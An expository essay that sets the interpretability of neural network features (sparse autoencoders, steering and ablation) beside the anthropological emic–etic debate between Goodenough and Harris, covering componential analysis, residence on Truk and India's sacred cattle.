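# Meaning and causal explanation as two aims for interpreting neural network features: Goodenough, Harris and the emic–etic distinction

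## Features in neural networks, and the insider and outsider views in anthropology

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends almost entirely on a very large set of numbers adjusted by training, rather than on rules a person wrote. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside such programs. They divide the internal activity into units called features, and describe a feature in two ways, by the inputs on which it is active and by how the output changes when the feature is changed. Anthropologists also describe human practices in two ways. An emic description uses the distinctions that matter to the participants, while an etic description uses distinctions chosen by an outside observer. Ward Goodenough, who looked for meaning in the distinctions participants draw, usually represents the emic aim, and Marvin Harris, who explained practices by their causes and effects,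 the etic one.

### From text to a score for the next token

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate to come next. It first replaces each token with a list of numbers, called the token's embedding, and then passes these lists through a stack of layers. The numbers computed along the way are the network's activations. A single activation measures how strongly one neuron or feature is present on a given input.

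Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two working parts. The attention module moves information between positions in the text, so that the numbers at the word "it" can come to depend on a noun ten words back. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately; Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, associate it with transforming features and retrieving facts. Neither part overwrites what it receives. Each computes an update, and the network adds that update to a running total called the residual stream. The survey credits this picture, of a shared channel to which every component adds, to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. If $h_0$ is the embedding and $h_L$ the stream after the last of $L$ layers, then

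$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ are the lists of numbers that the two parts of layer $k$ contribute.

Finally, the network multiplies the residual stream at the last position by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Since the final stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum. In a tutorial, the Bau Lab, an academic interpretability group, uses this to split a prediction into the contributions of separate components. This description leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that researchers can mostly absorb into the neighbouring matrices.

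### Features and sparse autoencoders

A single neuron, one number in one layer's list, is often a poor unit to study. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe how one neuron may respond to images of both cats and cars. The usual explanation is superposition. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles, so a network can store more features than it has neurons, with some interference between them. The interference does little harm when few features are present at once. Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large models as a hypothesis, not an established fact, and they point to work in which neurons with several unrelated meanings arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

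Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed patterns across many neurons. They have a further reason to do so in the residual stream, because nothing in the architecture singles out the individual axes, and one could rotate the whole space without changing the computation that matters. The strength of a feature with direction $\phi$ is roughly the projection $\phi^\top h$, or how far the stream $h$ extends along $\phi$. This works well for many concepts but badly for others. Some concepts seem to lie on curved surfaces or in several interacting subspaces, and no single direction captures them.

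Researchers have not settled on a definition of a feature. Bereska and Gavves define features as the units of a network's representations that do not break down into simpler independent factors. They deliberately do not require that people be able to name a feature, since a network may rely on patterns that people cannot perceive. Barez and colleagues tie a feature to a concept, and require that the feature's activation both predict the concept and be causally relevant to the concept's presence or expression. Their definition therefore includes both of the descriptions in the opening paragraph, but it does not specify what to call a direction that meets only one of these requirements.

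The most common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. *LangFIR* (2026), a paper on steering the language in which a model replies, gives the standard form:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

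Here $x$ is the activation from the residual stream. The encoder turns it into a long list $f$ of feature activations, with ReLU setting every negative entry to zero, and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions to give a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature direction. Training pushes two quantities down together, the reconstruction error and a penalty on the use of features:

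$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|.$$

A made-up example in two dimensions shows what the penalty does. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary holds three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild the activation from three units of (1, 0) and four of (0, 1), at a penalty of $7\lambda$, or from five units of (0.6, 0.8), at a penalty of $5\lambda$. Both reconstructions are exact, so the penalty favours the single direction. Real dictionaries are far larger. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and work of this kind has produced dictionaries with millions of entries.

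These entries start out unlabeled, so *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes (simple detectors, each for some property) with unknown labels. People or other language models add the labels later, most often by looking at the text on which a feature is most active.

The dictionary also depends on how the researcher built it. In a badly tuned SAE, 10 to 50 per cent of the entries may be dead, meaning they almost never activate. Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting values often share fewer than half their features, according to Barez and colleagues, although broad clusters of meaning and frequent, clear features are more consistent. A larger dictionary may split one feature into several. The sparsity penalty can also leave gaps in what a feature covers. For example, a feature for words that start with S may fail to activate on "short" because a narrower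 feature for that one word has absorbed part of its direction. So the units come partly from the network and partly from the observer's instrument, and any comparison with the categories of a human community has to allow for that.

### Steering and ablation

An SAE only shows which features are active. Researchers find out what a feature does by intervening on it while the model runs. In steering, they change the feature's activation, usually by increasing it, and observe the output. *Steering LLMs?* clamps the feature, fixing it at a chosen value $\alpha$ regardless of the input. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) instead adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream at each step of text generation, $r_t \leftarrow r_t + \alpha d_i$, which raises the feature by a fixed amount from its current value.

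Ablation goes the other way and removes the feature's contribution. For a direction $w$, one version subtracts everything in the stream that lies along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

If removing information makes the model worse at some task, that information contributed to its performance. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may store the same information elsewhere or reach the same output in another way.

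In the two-dimensional example, clamping the feature (0.6, 0.8) at 10 instead of 5 moves the stream from (3, 4) to (6, 8), and ablating it moves the stream to (0, 0). Suppose this happens at the last layer, and that one token's row in the unembedding matrix is (1, 0.5). The token's logit is 5 before any intervention, 10 after steering and 0 after ablation. Another token, with the row (0.8, −0.6), has a logit of 0 in all three cases, and the feature doesn't affect it at any strength. In a real network, the change usually happens many layers before the end and passes through the later layers, so researchers have to run the model to measure its effect.

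The best-known demonstration comes from the Claude 3 Sonnet study. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recounts that when the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was turned up far enough, the model spoke as though it were the bridge and mentioned it in almost every reply. This effect gives only limited support for the feature's name because, as *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objected, the feature is mostly active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge.

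Demonstrations of one feature at a time make cherry-picking easy, and more recent work samples features at random. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* drew 300 live features from each SAE, had a language model describe each one, and steered each feature that had a valid description, using three prompts. Another model, GPT-5.1, then rated whether the steered text was more or less related to the described concept than the unsteered text, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 meant no difference. A score of 4 or more counted as success. This procedure checks a description derived from a feature's activity against the feature's effect, because the two can differ.

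### Phonemes, minimal pairs and Pike's two terms

The words "emic" and "etic" come from the study of speech sounds. Phonetics describes the sounds people produce, including any difference that an instrument or a trained ear can detect, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate, where the tongue sits, or how much breath escapes. Its categories apply to every language, so the International Phonetic Alphabet uses the same symbol for the first sound of the French *cher* and the English *sheep*. Phonemics covers only the differences that distinguish one word from another for speakers of a particular language.

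The English word "paper" contains two p-sounds. The first is aspirated, meaning that it comes with a small puff of breath, and linguists write it as [pʰ]. The second has little or no aspiration. A phonetic transcription marks this difference, but most English speakers have never noticed it, and for them both sounds are the same phoneme, /p/. Nor do they notice that the k-sound is aspirated in "kit" but not in "skill", an example from the New World Encyclopedia. Unlike English speakers, Hindi speakers use much the same physical difference to tell words apart. In Hindi, *pal* means "moment" and *phal*, with an aspirated p, means "fruit".

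Linguists find phonemes with the minimal-pair test. They replace one sound in a word and ask a native speaker whether the result is still the same word. Replacing the first sound of "rip" with an l-sound gives "lip", a different word, so /r/ and /l/ are separate phonemes in English. Replacing the first p-sound of "paper" with an unaspirated one makes the word sound slightly odd, but it is still "paper". Followers of the linguist Leonard Bloomfield had tried to define phonemes without referring to minds. Harris (1976), in *History and Significance of the Emic/Etic Distinction*, answered that somebody still had to judge "same" or "different", and that only a native speaker could. He added that a phoneme has no meaning of its own. The sound /p/ counts as a phoneme because swapping it for another sound makes a difference to speakers of the language.

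Kenneth Pike, the American linguist who made this into a general theory, had practical reasons to care about it. He worked with the Summer Institute of Linguistics, a Christian organisation that translates the Bible into lesser-known languages, and a translator who has to devise an alphabet needs to know which differences in sound need their own letter. The handbook chapter *The Phoneme* notes that Pike subtitled his 1947 textbook *Phonemics* "A technique for reducing languages to writing". In the 1950s he set out to treat all human behaviour as linguists treated speech, and he formed the terms "etic" and "emic" by cutting "phon-" from "phonetic" and "phonemic". The book that introduced them appeared in three volumes, in 1954, 1955 and 1960, with a second edition in 1967. The National Academy of Sciences (2024) memoir of Pike calls the work "mammoth" at 762 pages.

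An etic description in Pike's sense, as Mostowlansky and Rota (2020) summarise it in *Emic and etic*, starts from a classification that the researcher has prepared in advance and can apply to any culture. For an emic description, the researcher takes one culture at a time and tries to discover which patterns its members treat as distinct, consciously or not. Pike gave the example of two identical statements on the floor of a parliament, where one speaker wants to get a bill passed and the other wants to block it by prolonging the debate. An observer who records only words and gestures would count two instances of one act, but the members present see two different acts.

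Pike called the emic and etic views "two basic standpoints" from which an observer can describe behaviour, and compared them to the two pictures in a stereoscopic image, which show the same thing from slightly different angles. In his scheme, a researcher reconstructs the emic account from what insiders do and say, although the popular labels "insider view" and "outsider view" can suggest that insiders write it themselves. He did not rank the two equally. Researchers would start with etic categories and gradually replace them with emic ones, completely in principle though "probably never in practice".

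### Two descriptions of one feature

A researcher who has isolated a direction in a residual stream could try to name it by its meaning to the model, whatever that phrase turns out to cover, or explain it by its effect on the model's outputs. Are these separate aims, so that someone could succeed at one and fail at the other, and if so, do they mirror the split between emic and etic description? A May 2026 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread discusses two features that both look like features for "green". Such features can be active on the same prompt but feed into entirely different later features, so that only one affects the output for that prompt. A label based on the activating text would not distinguish them. The subtitle of *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a label that names "an activation regime" and one that names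 "a causal axis". Interpretability researchers therefore already know that the two descriptions can differ. The anthropologists' dispute might add an account of why someone would want each of them.

The parallel is an analogy that needs testing. Neither Goodenough nor Harris wrote about neural network features, and there appears to be no published work that applies their dispute to them. The minimal-pair test is emic, but it is also an intervention, since the linguist changes one sound, holds the rest fixed and looks for a difference. The emic side therefore can't simply be matched with observing a feature and the etic side with intervening on it. The test's result is phonemic because a speaker decides whether the difference counts, and a network has no obvious counterpart to that speaker.

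It is a simplification to say, as people often do without a citation, that Goodenough was interested in what practices mean within a culture and Harris in explaining behaviour. In his 1976 article, Harris quoted Goodenough's definition of emics to support his account of the term, denied that emic and etic descriptions deal with superior and inferior realities, and wanted a theory of why the two sometimes agree and sometimes diverge. When Harris debated the terms in 1988, before about six hundred anthropologists in Phoenix, he debated Pike, not Goodenough.

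## Goodenough: meaning as the distinctions participants draw

Ward Goodenough applied the contrast between phonetics and phonemics to the rest of social life. Kirch (2015), in the memoir *Ward H. Goodenough*, traces this to a year-long course Goodenough took from the linguist George Trager as a graduate student at Yale. In 1947 Goodenough began fieldwork on Truk, a group of islands in Micronesia now called Chuuk. He reasoned that learning how to behave must be much like learning how to speak. People could learn acceptable behaviour only if it rested on a limited set of principles, as sentences rest on a grammar. For his doctorate he proposed to look for a "grammar of social behavior".

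Goodenough wanted a description of a culture to work like a grammar of English, which separates the sentences speakers would accept from those they would reject but does not predict what a speaker will say next. Boster, in *Categories and Cognitive Anthropology*, quotes Goodenough's 1957 definition of a society's culture as whatever a person has to know or believe to act acceptably to its members, in any role those members accept for themselves. Culture in this sense consists of the models people have in mind for perceiving and interpreting things such as houses, tools and behaviour, not the things themselves. An ethnography, a written account of one society, is then good enough if someone who followed it could pass as a native. Boster likens this to Turing's test for artificial intelligence.

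Predicting what people will actually do is a harder test. Appell (1980), in *Epistemological Issues in Anthropological Inquiry*, quotes the anthropologist Paul Kay on how this differs from predicting what people will think proper. Suppose the rule is that a couple lives with the husband's maternal kin group if that group holds territory and has uncultivated land. A researcher who knows only the rule can say which choices the neighbours will think proper. To predict where a particular couple will live, the researcher also has to know which group the husband belongs to and how much land it has. Kay concluded that a model of people's rules does not predict behaviour by itself, but can do so accurately when combined with the relevant facts.

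Goodenough later summed up the emic aim, in a phrase Harris quotes, as the "method of finding where something makes a difference for one's informants". Informants are the members of a society who answer a researcher's questions, and the phrase extends the minimal-pair test from sounds to anything people do. An example from Harris shows why the researcher has to ask. During fieldwork in a small Brazilian town, he noticed children coming to school or to the weekly market with only one shoe on. He thought it reasonable to infer that children like going barefoot and so prefer one shoe to two. When he asked the children and their parents, they said that two shoes were better. Siblings were sharing a pair because their families were poor.

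Longer observation might have corrected him, since an attentive visitor could notice a brother and sister each wearing half of the same pair. But Harris's point was that when an observer watches people in ordinary life, the distinctions are the observer's own. Any purpose the observer reads into their behavior is a guess, and "the way to get inside of people's heads is to talk with them".

### Componential analysis

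Goodenough's main tool was componential analysis, which he called "a method for forming and testing hypotheses about what words signify". In his encyclopedia entry *Componential Analysis*, he limits the method to what a word signifies and excludes its connotations. The word "cloudy" signifies the conditions that a sky must meet to count as cloudy, while the chill and rain it brings to mind are connotations.

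The researcher starts with a group of related words, such as kinship terms, and lists what people use each one to refer to. The list for the English word "uncle" includes either parent's brothers and half-brothers, and the husbands of either parent's sisters and half-sisters. The researcher then looks for attributes that everything on the list shares, and compares the list with those of other words to see which attributes set it apart. Goodenough considered this comparison the crucial step. The resulting definition of an uncle is a relative by blood or marriage who is male, two steps away, outside the direct line of descent and in an older generation, with any link by marriage falling in that older generation.

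To check the definition, the researcher changes one attribute at a time and asks which word now applies. Changing the sex gives "aunt", and increasing the distance gives "great-uncle". A man in the direct line is a grandfather, and a man in a younger generation is a nephew. If the link by marriage is on the speaker's own side, he is a wife's or husband's uncle. If "uncle" had still been acceptable after one of these changes, the changed attribute would not have belonged in the definition.

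Comparison also shows which words belong together, and the researcher's own language can mislead on this point. Trukese speakers class whales (*raaw*) as *iik*, along with most of what English speakers call fish. Trukese seems to have no grouping that corresponds to "animal". A researcher who used English categories would have put the whale with the mammals and missed the grouping that Trukese speakers make.

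### Three analyses of the same four words

Two yes-or-no components, generation and sex, are enough to distinguish the words "father", "mother", "son" and "daughter". Bond, in *HG2002*, a worked solution for university students, analyses them in much this way, but uses the direction of the relation "child of" instead of generation. But there is a third way to divide the four words into two pairs, with father and daughter in one pair and mother and son in the other. The last column of the table shows this division by recording whether the first two answers match.

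| Word | Older generation? | Male? | Do the two answers match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| father | yes | yes | yes |
| mother | yes | no | no |
| son | no | yes | no |
| daughter | no | no | yes |

Any two of the three columns are enough to identify every word. For example, a relative in the older generation whose answers do not match must be a "mother", and a male relative whose answers do not match must be a "son". So three different pairs of components (generation and sex, generation and matching, sex and matching) all perfectly fit the way English speakers use the words.

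Robbins Burling turned this into a general objection in 1964, in *Cognition and Componential Analysis: God's Truth or Hocus-Pocus?* Other anthropologists had noticed that alternative solutions were possible, but Burling complained that nobody had considered how many there were, or what that number implied for the claim that an analysis describes how people think. He still thought componential analysis had a "limited but real value".

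The number grows quickly. If $k$ yes-or-no components separate exactly $2^k$ words, the number of different sets of components that will do the job is

$$\frac{(2^k)!}{2^k\,k!}.$$

The top line counts the ways of giving each word its own combination of answers. Dividing by the bottom line removes duplicates that differ only in which answer counts as "yes" or in the order of the components. For four words this gives 24/8, or 3. For eight words and three components it gives 40,320/48, or 840. Boster's "most perfect example" of componential analysis also has eight words and three components. Harold Conklin showed that the eight pronouns of Hanunóo, a language of the Philippines, correspond to the eight combinations of answers to three questions: whether the speaker is included, whether the hearer is included, and whether the group is as small as it can be. However, 839 other sets of three components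 would separate the same pronouns.

Most of those alternatives look contrived, as does the matching column, but what seems contrived to an English speaker may be ordinary to someone else. One of Goodenough's own analyses shows why some caution is needed before ruling them out. On Moala, an island in Fiji, a man uses the same term, *wekaqu*, for his sister and his father's brother's daughter. His mother's brother's daughter is a *davolaqu*, the category from which he must choose a wife. Anthropologists had usually explained such terminologies by a division of society into two intermarrying halves, or by a custom of marrying a cross-cousin, the child of a parent's opposite-sex sibling. Moala has no such halves, and it forbids marriage with a real cross-cousin. Goodenough found that an odd-even rule sorts the terms. In the simplest cases, one counts the brother-sister pairs through which two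 people are related. A father and his brother are the same sex, so the count is zero, which is even. A mother and her brother make one pair, which is odd. The matching column is also an odd-even rule, since "father" has two yes answers in the first two columns, "daughter" has none, and "mother" and "son" have one each.

Burling held that rules for residence, grammar or kinship "stand or fall on their ability to account for observable phenomena", and that whether they are psychologically real is a separate question. Harris disagreed, arguing that a rule that exists only in the observer's head cannot explain how people classify their relatives. He granted that observers often arrive at rival rules, but said they should test them by predicting what informants will judge acceptable. For example, an observer who knows that a society forbids sex between close relatives might predict that its members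 will also say that certain cousins must not marry, but the members may not say this. Harris thought that if two rules predict the judgements equally well, researchers must grant them equal psychological "reality" (his quotation marks).

This works well against a rule that makes a wrong prediction, but it cannot separate the three analyses of the four kinship words. They agree on every possible use of those words, so all three are equally real by Harris's criterion. The criterion can distinguish between them if the researcher asks about more than which word applies. Suppose that people find two words more alike the more components they share, and an informant has to say which of the other three words is least like "father". An informant who relies on generation and sex should answer "daughter", which differs from "father" on both. One who relies on generation and matching should answer "son",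 and one who relies on sex and matching should answer "mother". The test depends on the assumption about similarity, which would need its own evidence. Appell writes that practitioners had presented their analyses as the "real" cognitive world of a society's members until Burling's article, and that afterwards they needed additional methods of some such kind to support the claim.

Some researchers have also tried to narrow the choice in advance. Wierzbicka (1987), in *Kinship semantics*, argued that analysing kinship terms into lexical universals, meanings for which every language has a word, can reveal their psychologically real meaning. Her method would presumably exclude the matching column, but it would also require evidence that people think in these universals.

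Goodenough accepted that several models can fit one terminology. He observed that they mostly agree at the top of the structure and differ at the middle and lower levels, and he left open whether participants get their "feel" for how things work from any one of them. According to Appell, he and Anthony Wallace both pointed out in 1965 that people can therefore use the terms in the same way while having different models, which makes it doubtful that a society's members share a culture in the sense of having the same model in their heads. Interpretability researchers have a similar difficulty when two sparse autoencoders find different features in the same network.

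### Rules that people cannot state

People need not know the rules they follow, just as English speakers may not have noticed that "paper" has two different p-sounds. Harris also cites the ending of "lovingly", which speakers use correctly though they may be unable to say what it means. A linguist works out its meaning from where it recurs. Other rules are conscious, such as the advice not to use double negatives or the rules of poker, and informants can state them. In either case, Harris wrote, the aim is to describe the structure of the "program" that generates people's judgements of what differs from what and what is appropriate. The researcher constructs this program from the judgements informants supply.

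Constructing a program does not show that people have it. Goodenough derived the Moala rule by diagramming kin relations from another anthropologist's published data. Harris complained about analyses in which a scholar in New Haven works from published reports on dead or anonymous informants in the Trobriand Islands and cannot question them further. His complaint also applies to the Moala analysis. The odd-even rule fits the published lists and rules out two older explanations, but the fit alone does not establish that the people of Moala use it.

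It is also unclear how much of a culture the method can describe. Few sets of words are as orderly as the Hanunóo pronouns. Boster explains that with six yes-or-no attributes, a language needs 64 words to name every combination, but only 12 to name the attributes' values separately. Naming every combination is worthwhile only if people refer to them constantly, as they do with pronouns. Soils vary in colour and texture, but the K'ekchi Maya farmers whom Boster worked with sorted them mainly into good earth and bad earth, according to whether maize would grow. Savage Minds' *Vale Ward Goodenough* (2013), an admiring obituary, lists among the standing criticisms of his work that culture is not like phonemes, and that he reduced shared meaning to what happens in individual heads. Appell (1973), in *The Distinction Between Ethnography and Ethnology and Other Issues in Cognitive Structuralism*,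 argues that social behaviour is less automatic than speech and that much of it happens too rarely to supply as many examples as linguists have. People also often have explicit theories of how their society works, and use them to guide what they do.

### Where a married man lives on Truk

The best-known case in which the emic aim changed a result concerns where couples live after marriage, which anthropologists use to classify societies. LibreTexts' *Postmarital Residence Patterns* defines patrilocal residence as living with or near the husband's family. In avunculocal residence, the couple lives with or near the husband's mother's brother. The University of Hawaii's *Post Marital Residency* notes that avunculocal residence occurs only where descent is matrilineal, meaning that people belong to their mother's kin group. This arrangement keeps the men of the group together on its land.

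Goodenough and another anthropologist, John Fischer, each took a census of households on Truk, and their counts of residence types differed significantly. Part of the difference came from households where a married man lived with his father, and the father lived with his own mother-in-law. Fischer recorded these as patrilocal because the son lived with his father, which is what the word means under a definition that a census-taker could use anywhere in the world.

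Goodenough recorded the same arrangement as avunculocal, even though the mother's brother lived somewhere else. The household was that of the father's mother-in-law, who was the young man's maternal grandmother. Since the Trukese traced descent through women, the young man belonged to her kin group, and his father, who had married in, did not. So by living with his father, the young man was living with his mother's people, which is also where an avunculocal rule would place him. Goodenough held that true patrilocal residence could appear on Truk only after "a fundamental change" in its cultural principles. He later traced the disagreement to different ideas of what the Trukese thought they were choosing between.

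In the 1956 article on the dispute, which Appell quotes, Goodenough argues that people choose where to live by the criteria of their own culture, not by criteria that "exist only in the heads of the anthropologists". A comparative category such as "patrilocal" has to be independent of any one culture, so it is the wrong tool for classifying an individual's choice. Goodenough had already remarked in 1951 that a census sums up the results of many decisions at one moment without revealing the rules behind them. Two islands could have the same proportion of sons living with their fathers for different reasons.

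Harris replied that Fischer had followed an etic strategy without saying so, while Goodenough had followed an emic one openly. He cited Glenn Petersen's argument that Fischer's view was at least as viable, because residence on Truk was shifting, either towards patrilocality or towards a pattern in which couples could live with either spouse's kin. This is a serious difficulty for Goodenough. If the traditional principles determine how each household is classified, a son who lives with his father for new reasons will still count as avunculocal, and the records may not show the change until it is well advanced. Goodenough's classification is better for understanding what a Trukese man is choosing between, so long as the old principles hold. Fischer's makes it easier to compare Truk with other societies and, if Petersen was right, to notice that the old principles are weakening.

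### Emic description and the need for etics

In the 1956 article Goodenough wrote that what ethnographers do "is, and must be kept, independent" of what comparative anthropologists do. Appell thinks Goodenough overdrew the contrast, and identifies a paradox in it. If every culture gives its members their own way of dividing up experience, and an ethnographer must bring no prior categories to the field, then only an ethnographer without a culture could do the work. Linguists had never tried to work without prior categories. The phoneme is the linguist's own concept, which linguists bring to every language and use to form hypotheses about it.

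By 1964 Goodenough had revised his position and wanted anthropologists to build general models out of their descriptions of particular societies, then use these as "a kit of things to look for" in the next one. Such a kit already existed for kinship. In 1909 Alfred Kroeber had listed eight distinctions that kinship terms may mark, including generation, sex, relative age, and whether the relation is by blood or by marriage. A researcher in a new place can try each of them and keep those that make a difference to the people there. If none of the eight separates two terms that people do distinguish, the researcher has to find a new distinction, as Goodenough did with odd and even on Moala, and other researchers can then look for it elsewhere. In his words, "emic description requires etics", and each attempt at such a description adds to the stock of etic concepts. He told Harris that he agreed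 "heartily" about the importance of etics, and that they really differed over whether emic work competed with etics or contributed to it.

Harris did not accept that the kit was etic. He replied that Kroeber's distinctions were meant to capture what speakers have in their heads, and that finding them in many societies does not make them etic: "Once an eme, always an eme." Goodenough had accused Harris of failing to learn the "culture" of the people he criticised. Harris saw considerable merit in the charge and made it in turn, saying that Goodenough had failed to learn the culture of cultural materialism, Harris's research programme.

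Goodenough was interested in both comparison and causes. Kirch counts him among those who regarded ethnography as a science, and describes his use of controlled comparison to test hypotheses about how cultural variables are related and to work out which cultures share an ancestor. In a 1955 paper on the Pacific, he showed that the organisation of descent groups could change with the amount of farmland on small islands, which is a material explanation of a social form. But in 1964 he called a community's observable way of life "an artifact of the ideational order of its members", meaning a product of the ideas in their minds. Appell objected that researchers learn about those ideas only through behaviour, including speech, so ethnographers can hardly set behaviour aside as a mere by-product. Harris went further and treated thought as the product of behaviour.

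## Harris: explaining a practice by its causes and effects

Marvin Harris wanted to know why most Hindus will not kill cattle and why Aztec priests sacrificed captives by the thousand, and he did not expect the participants to know. He introduced his research programme, cultural materialism, in his 1968 history of anthropology, *The Rise of Anthropological Theory*. According to Buzney and Marcoux's teaching summary, *Cultural Materialism*, the programme divides a society into three levels. Infrastructure covers how people get food and other necessities, and how they raise or limit their numbers. Structure is the organisation of households and political power, and superstructure includes religion, ritual and other symbols. Harris argued that infrastructure "probabilistically" determines structure, which determines superstructure in the same way. A researcher trying to explain a puzzling belief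 should therefore look first at food, work and population, though the search may find nothing because the relationship is only probabilistic.

### Thought and behaviour, participants and observers

Harris drew two distinctions that readers often confuse with each other. One is between thought and behaviour. His term "behaviour stream" covers all human body movements, large and small, and their effects on the surroundings. Thought covers everything that people think and feel. Harris based this distinction on how a researcher has to study each. The researcher has to talk to a man to find out what he thinks about his ox, but anyone watching can record that he ploughed a field with it.

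The other separation concerns whose categories a description uses, regardless of who supplies the facts. Harris said he kept Pike's terms because participants describe their own behaviour as well as their thoughts, so "emic" cannot simply mean "mental". He cites Roger Sanjek's work on mapping social networks. In the emic version, informants name only the people who are significant to them. In the etic version, the researcher encourages them to recall everyone they dealt with, significant or not. Both lists come from the informant's memory, but the second is etic because the observer sets the rule for whom to include.

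Burling accused Harris of "squeezing out the middle ground" between ideas and behaviour. Harris answered that he meant to, because he found it intolerable that an anthropologist might be unable to say whether a piece of data was an idea in someone's head or something that had happened. He still held that everything people experience or do is real, but that some of it is more useful than the rest for explaining why they act as they do. He took from Marx and Engels the plan of starting from people's material conditions, but criticised their wording because it seemed to class ideas as imaginary. The thought of a flying shaman is a real event in somebody's mind, even though a flying shaman is imaginary.

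Harris also wanted researchers to keep emic and etic descriptions separate until they could compare them. Unlike Pike, he did not want to convert either into the other, because merging them would remove any differences before anyone had explained them.

### Rules and what people do

Harris argued in the title of a 1975 article that someone could master every rule for behaving like a native and still not know how natives behave. The wording recalls Goodenough's test of a good ethnography. Harris accepted using rules to explain people's judgements of what is proper, but denied that they could predict the behaviour stream. He regarded the belief that rules could predict it as the central principle of the idealist anthropology he opposed.

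People can know a rule, sincerely endorse it and act otherwise. Paul Kay proposed to predict behavior by combining the rules with the relevant facts. This works when people apply the rule to their circumstances, but Harris thought he had found a case among Indian farmers where the stated rule and the facts together gave the wrong prediction.

### India's sacred cattle

According to the University of Hawaii's *Emic and Etic Perspectives*, a page for students, most Hindus refrain from killing cattle because they believe it is morally wrong and find the act repulsive and defiling, and eating beef would make them physically ill. Not all Indians share this view. Staples, who writes about beef-eating in India, describes its symbolic value as "highly contested". In some settings people regard it as a mark of cosmopolitan sophistication, while in others they condemn it as an unclean practice that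 threatens the Hindu majority. Activists for the Dalits, the castes once treated as untouchable, call the opposition to beef "cultural fascism". An emic account of the taboo therefore has to specify whose distinctions it reports.

Harris began with the uses of cattle. Oxen pull ploughs and carts, dung serves as fertiliser and cooking fuel, and cows give milk. According to the Hawaii page, most Indian farmers have only about an acre and can afford neither machinery nor chemical fertiliser. A family that ate its ox during a famine could not plough when the rains returned. Harris argued that a religious ban protects people from the temptation to eat their oxen, and that the stronger the temptation, the greater "the need for divine interdiction".

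His most striking evidence, in his 1979 book *Cultural Materialism: The Struggle for a Science of Culture*, concerns calves. He asked farmers in Trivandrum district, in the southern state of Kerala, how their cattle had died. All of them supported the ban on slaughter and said they would never kill or starve an animal. But the life histories he collected showed that male calves died at almost twice the rate of females, and among cattle under a year old there were only 67 males for every 100 females. The farmers knew that more males died and attributed this to weakness. Several added that the males ate less, and one or two said that males got only a few seconds at their mothers' teats. Kerala's farmers had little use for oxen. In the northern state of Uttar Pradesh, where conditions were different, Harris reported more than 200 oxen for every 100 cows.

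In the same book he used the calves to illustrate the four combinations that his two separations produce.

| | In the farmers' terms | In the observer's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | No calves starve to death | Male calves starve to death |
| Thought | Every calf has a right to live | When feed is scarce, let the males starve |

Given the farmers' rule and the shortage of feed, one might expect thin calves of both sexes, but not that males would die so much more often. The rule in the bottom right-hand corner would predict this difference, but no farmer stated that rule. Harris inferred it from the deaths, and the same kind of inference had misled him about the Brazilian children with one shoe. The remark about the teats suggests that some owners knew roughly what was happening. That doesn't show they had a policy of letting males starve, because an owner who gives the milk to the more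 useful animal each morning may never consider the combined effect of those choices.

The contrast between the two states counts against the farmers' own explanation, since if male calves were simply weaker, they should be scarce everywhere. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the Kerala ratio is for calves, the Uttar Pradesh ratio is for adults, and owners also buy and sell animals. Harris returned to the subject with two co-authors in *Bovine Sex and Species Ratios in India* (Vaidyanathan, Nair and Harris, 1982). Village Square's much later report, *The unsuitable boy of India's cattle economy*, describes a dairy farmer who keeps only females. He said that half of newborn males die naturally within six months, while nearly all the females reach adulthood. He sells the surviving males for 500 to 600 rupees each because they will be of no economic use as adults. Village Square considers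 it highly possible that he is weeding the males out. The farmer gives the economic reason himself, so his account differs from Harris's mainly in calling the deaths natural.

### Three things "function" can mean

Anthropologists often describe such a finding by saying that a practice has a function, a word with at least three meanings. It can mean any effect, such as the traffic delays caused by cattle wandering through an Indian town, though nobody supposes the cattle are there to cause them. It can mean a role in a working system, such as oxen pulling the plough on a farm that could not grow grain without them. It can also mean the reason a practice arose or persists. A role alone does not explain why a practice arose or persists. Farmers also depend on wells and seed grain, but that dependence alone would not explain why a particular group treated them as sacred. The same distinction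 will matter for network features, because changing a feature and watching the output reveals an effect, which does not by itself explain why the feature arose.

Harris needs the last of these meanings, because he set out to explain why the taboo exists. A benefit can explain the practice that produces it only if some process lets the benefit keep the practice going. Buzney and Marcoux describe Harris's process as selection. A society takes up a change in technology or population if the change increases its capacity to produce and reproduce, even when the change conflicts with its institutions and beliefs. It takes up a new religious idea only if the idea does not reduce people's ability to meet their basic needs. But societies do not choose the way farmers do, so Harris has to specify who kept up the practice and what happened to those who did not.

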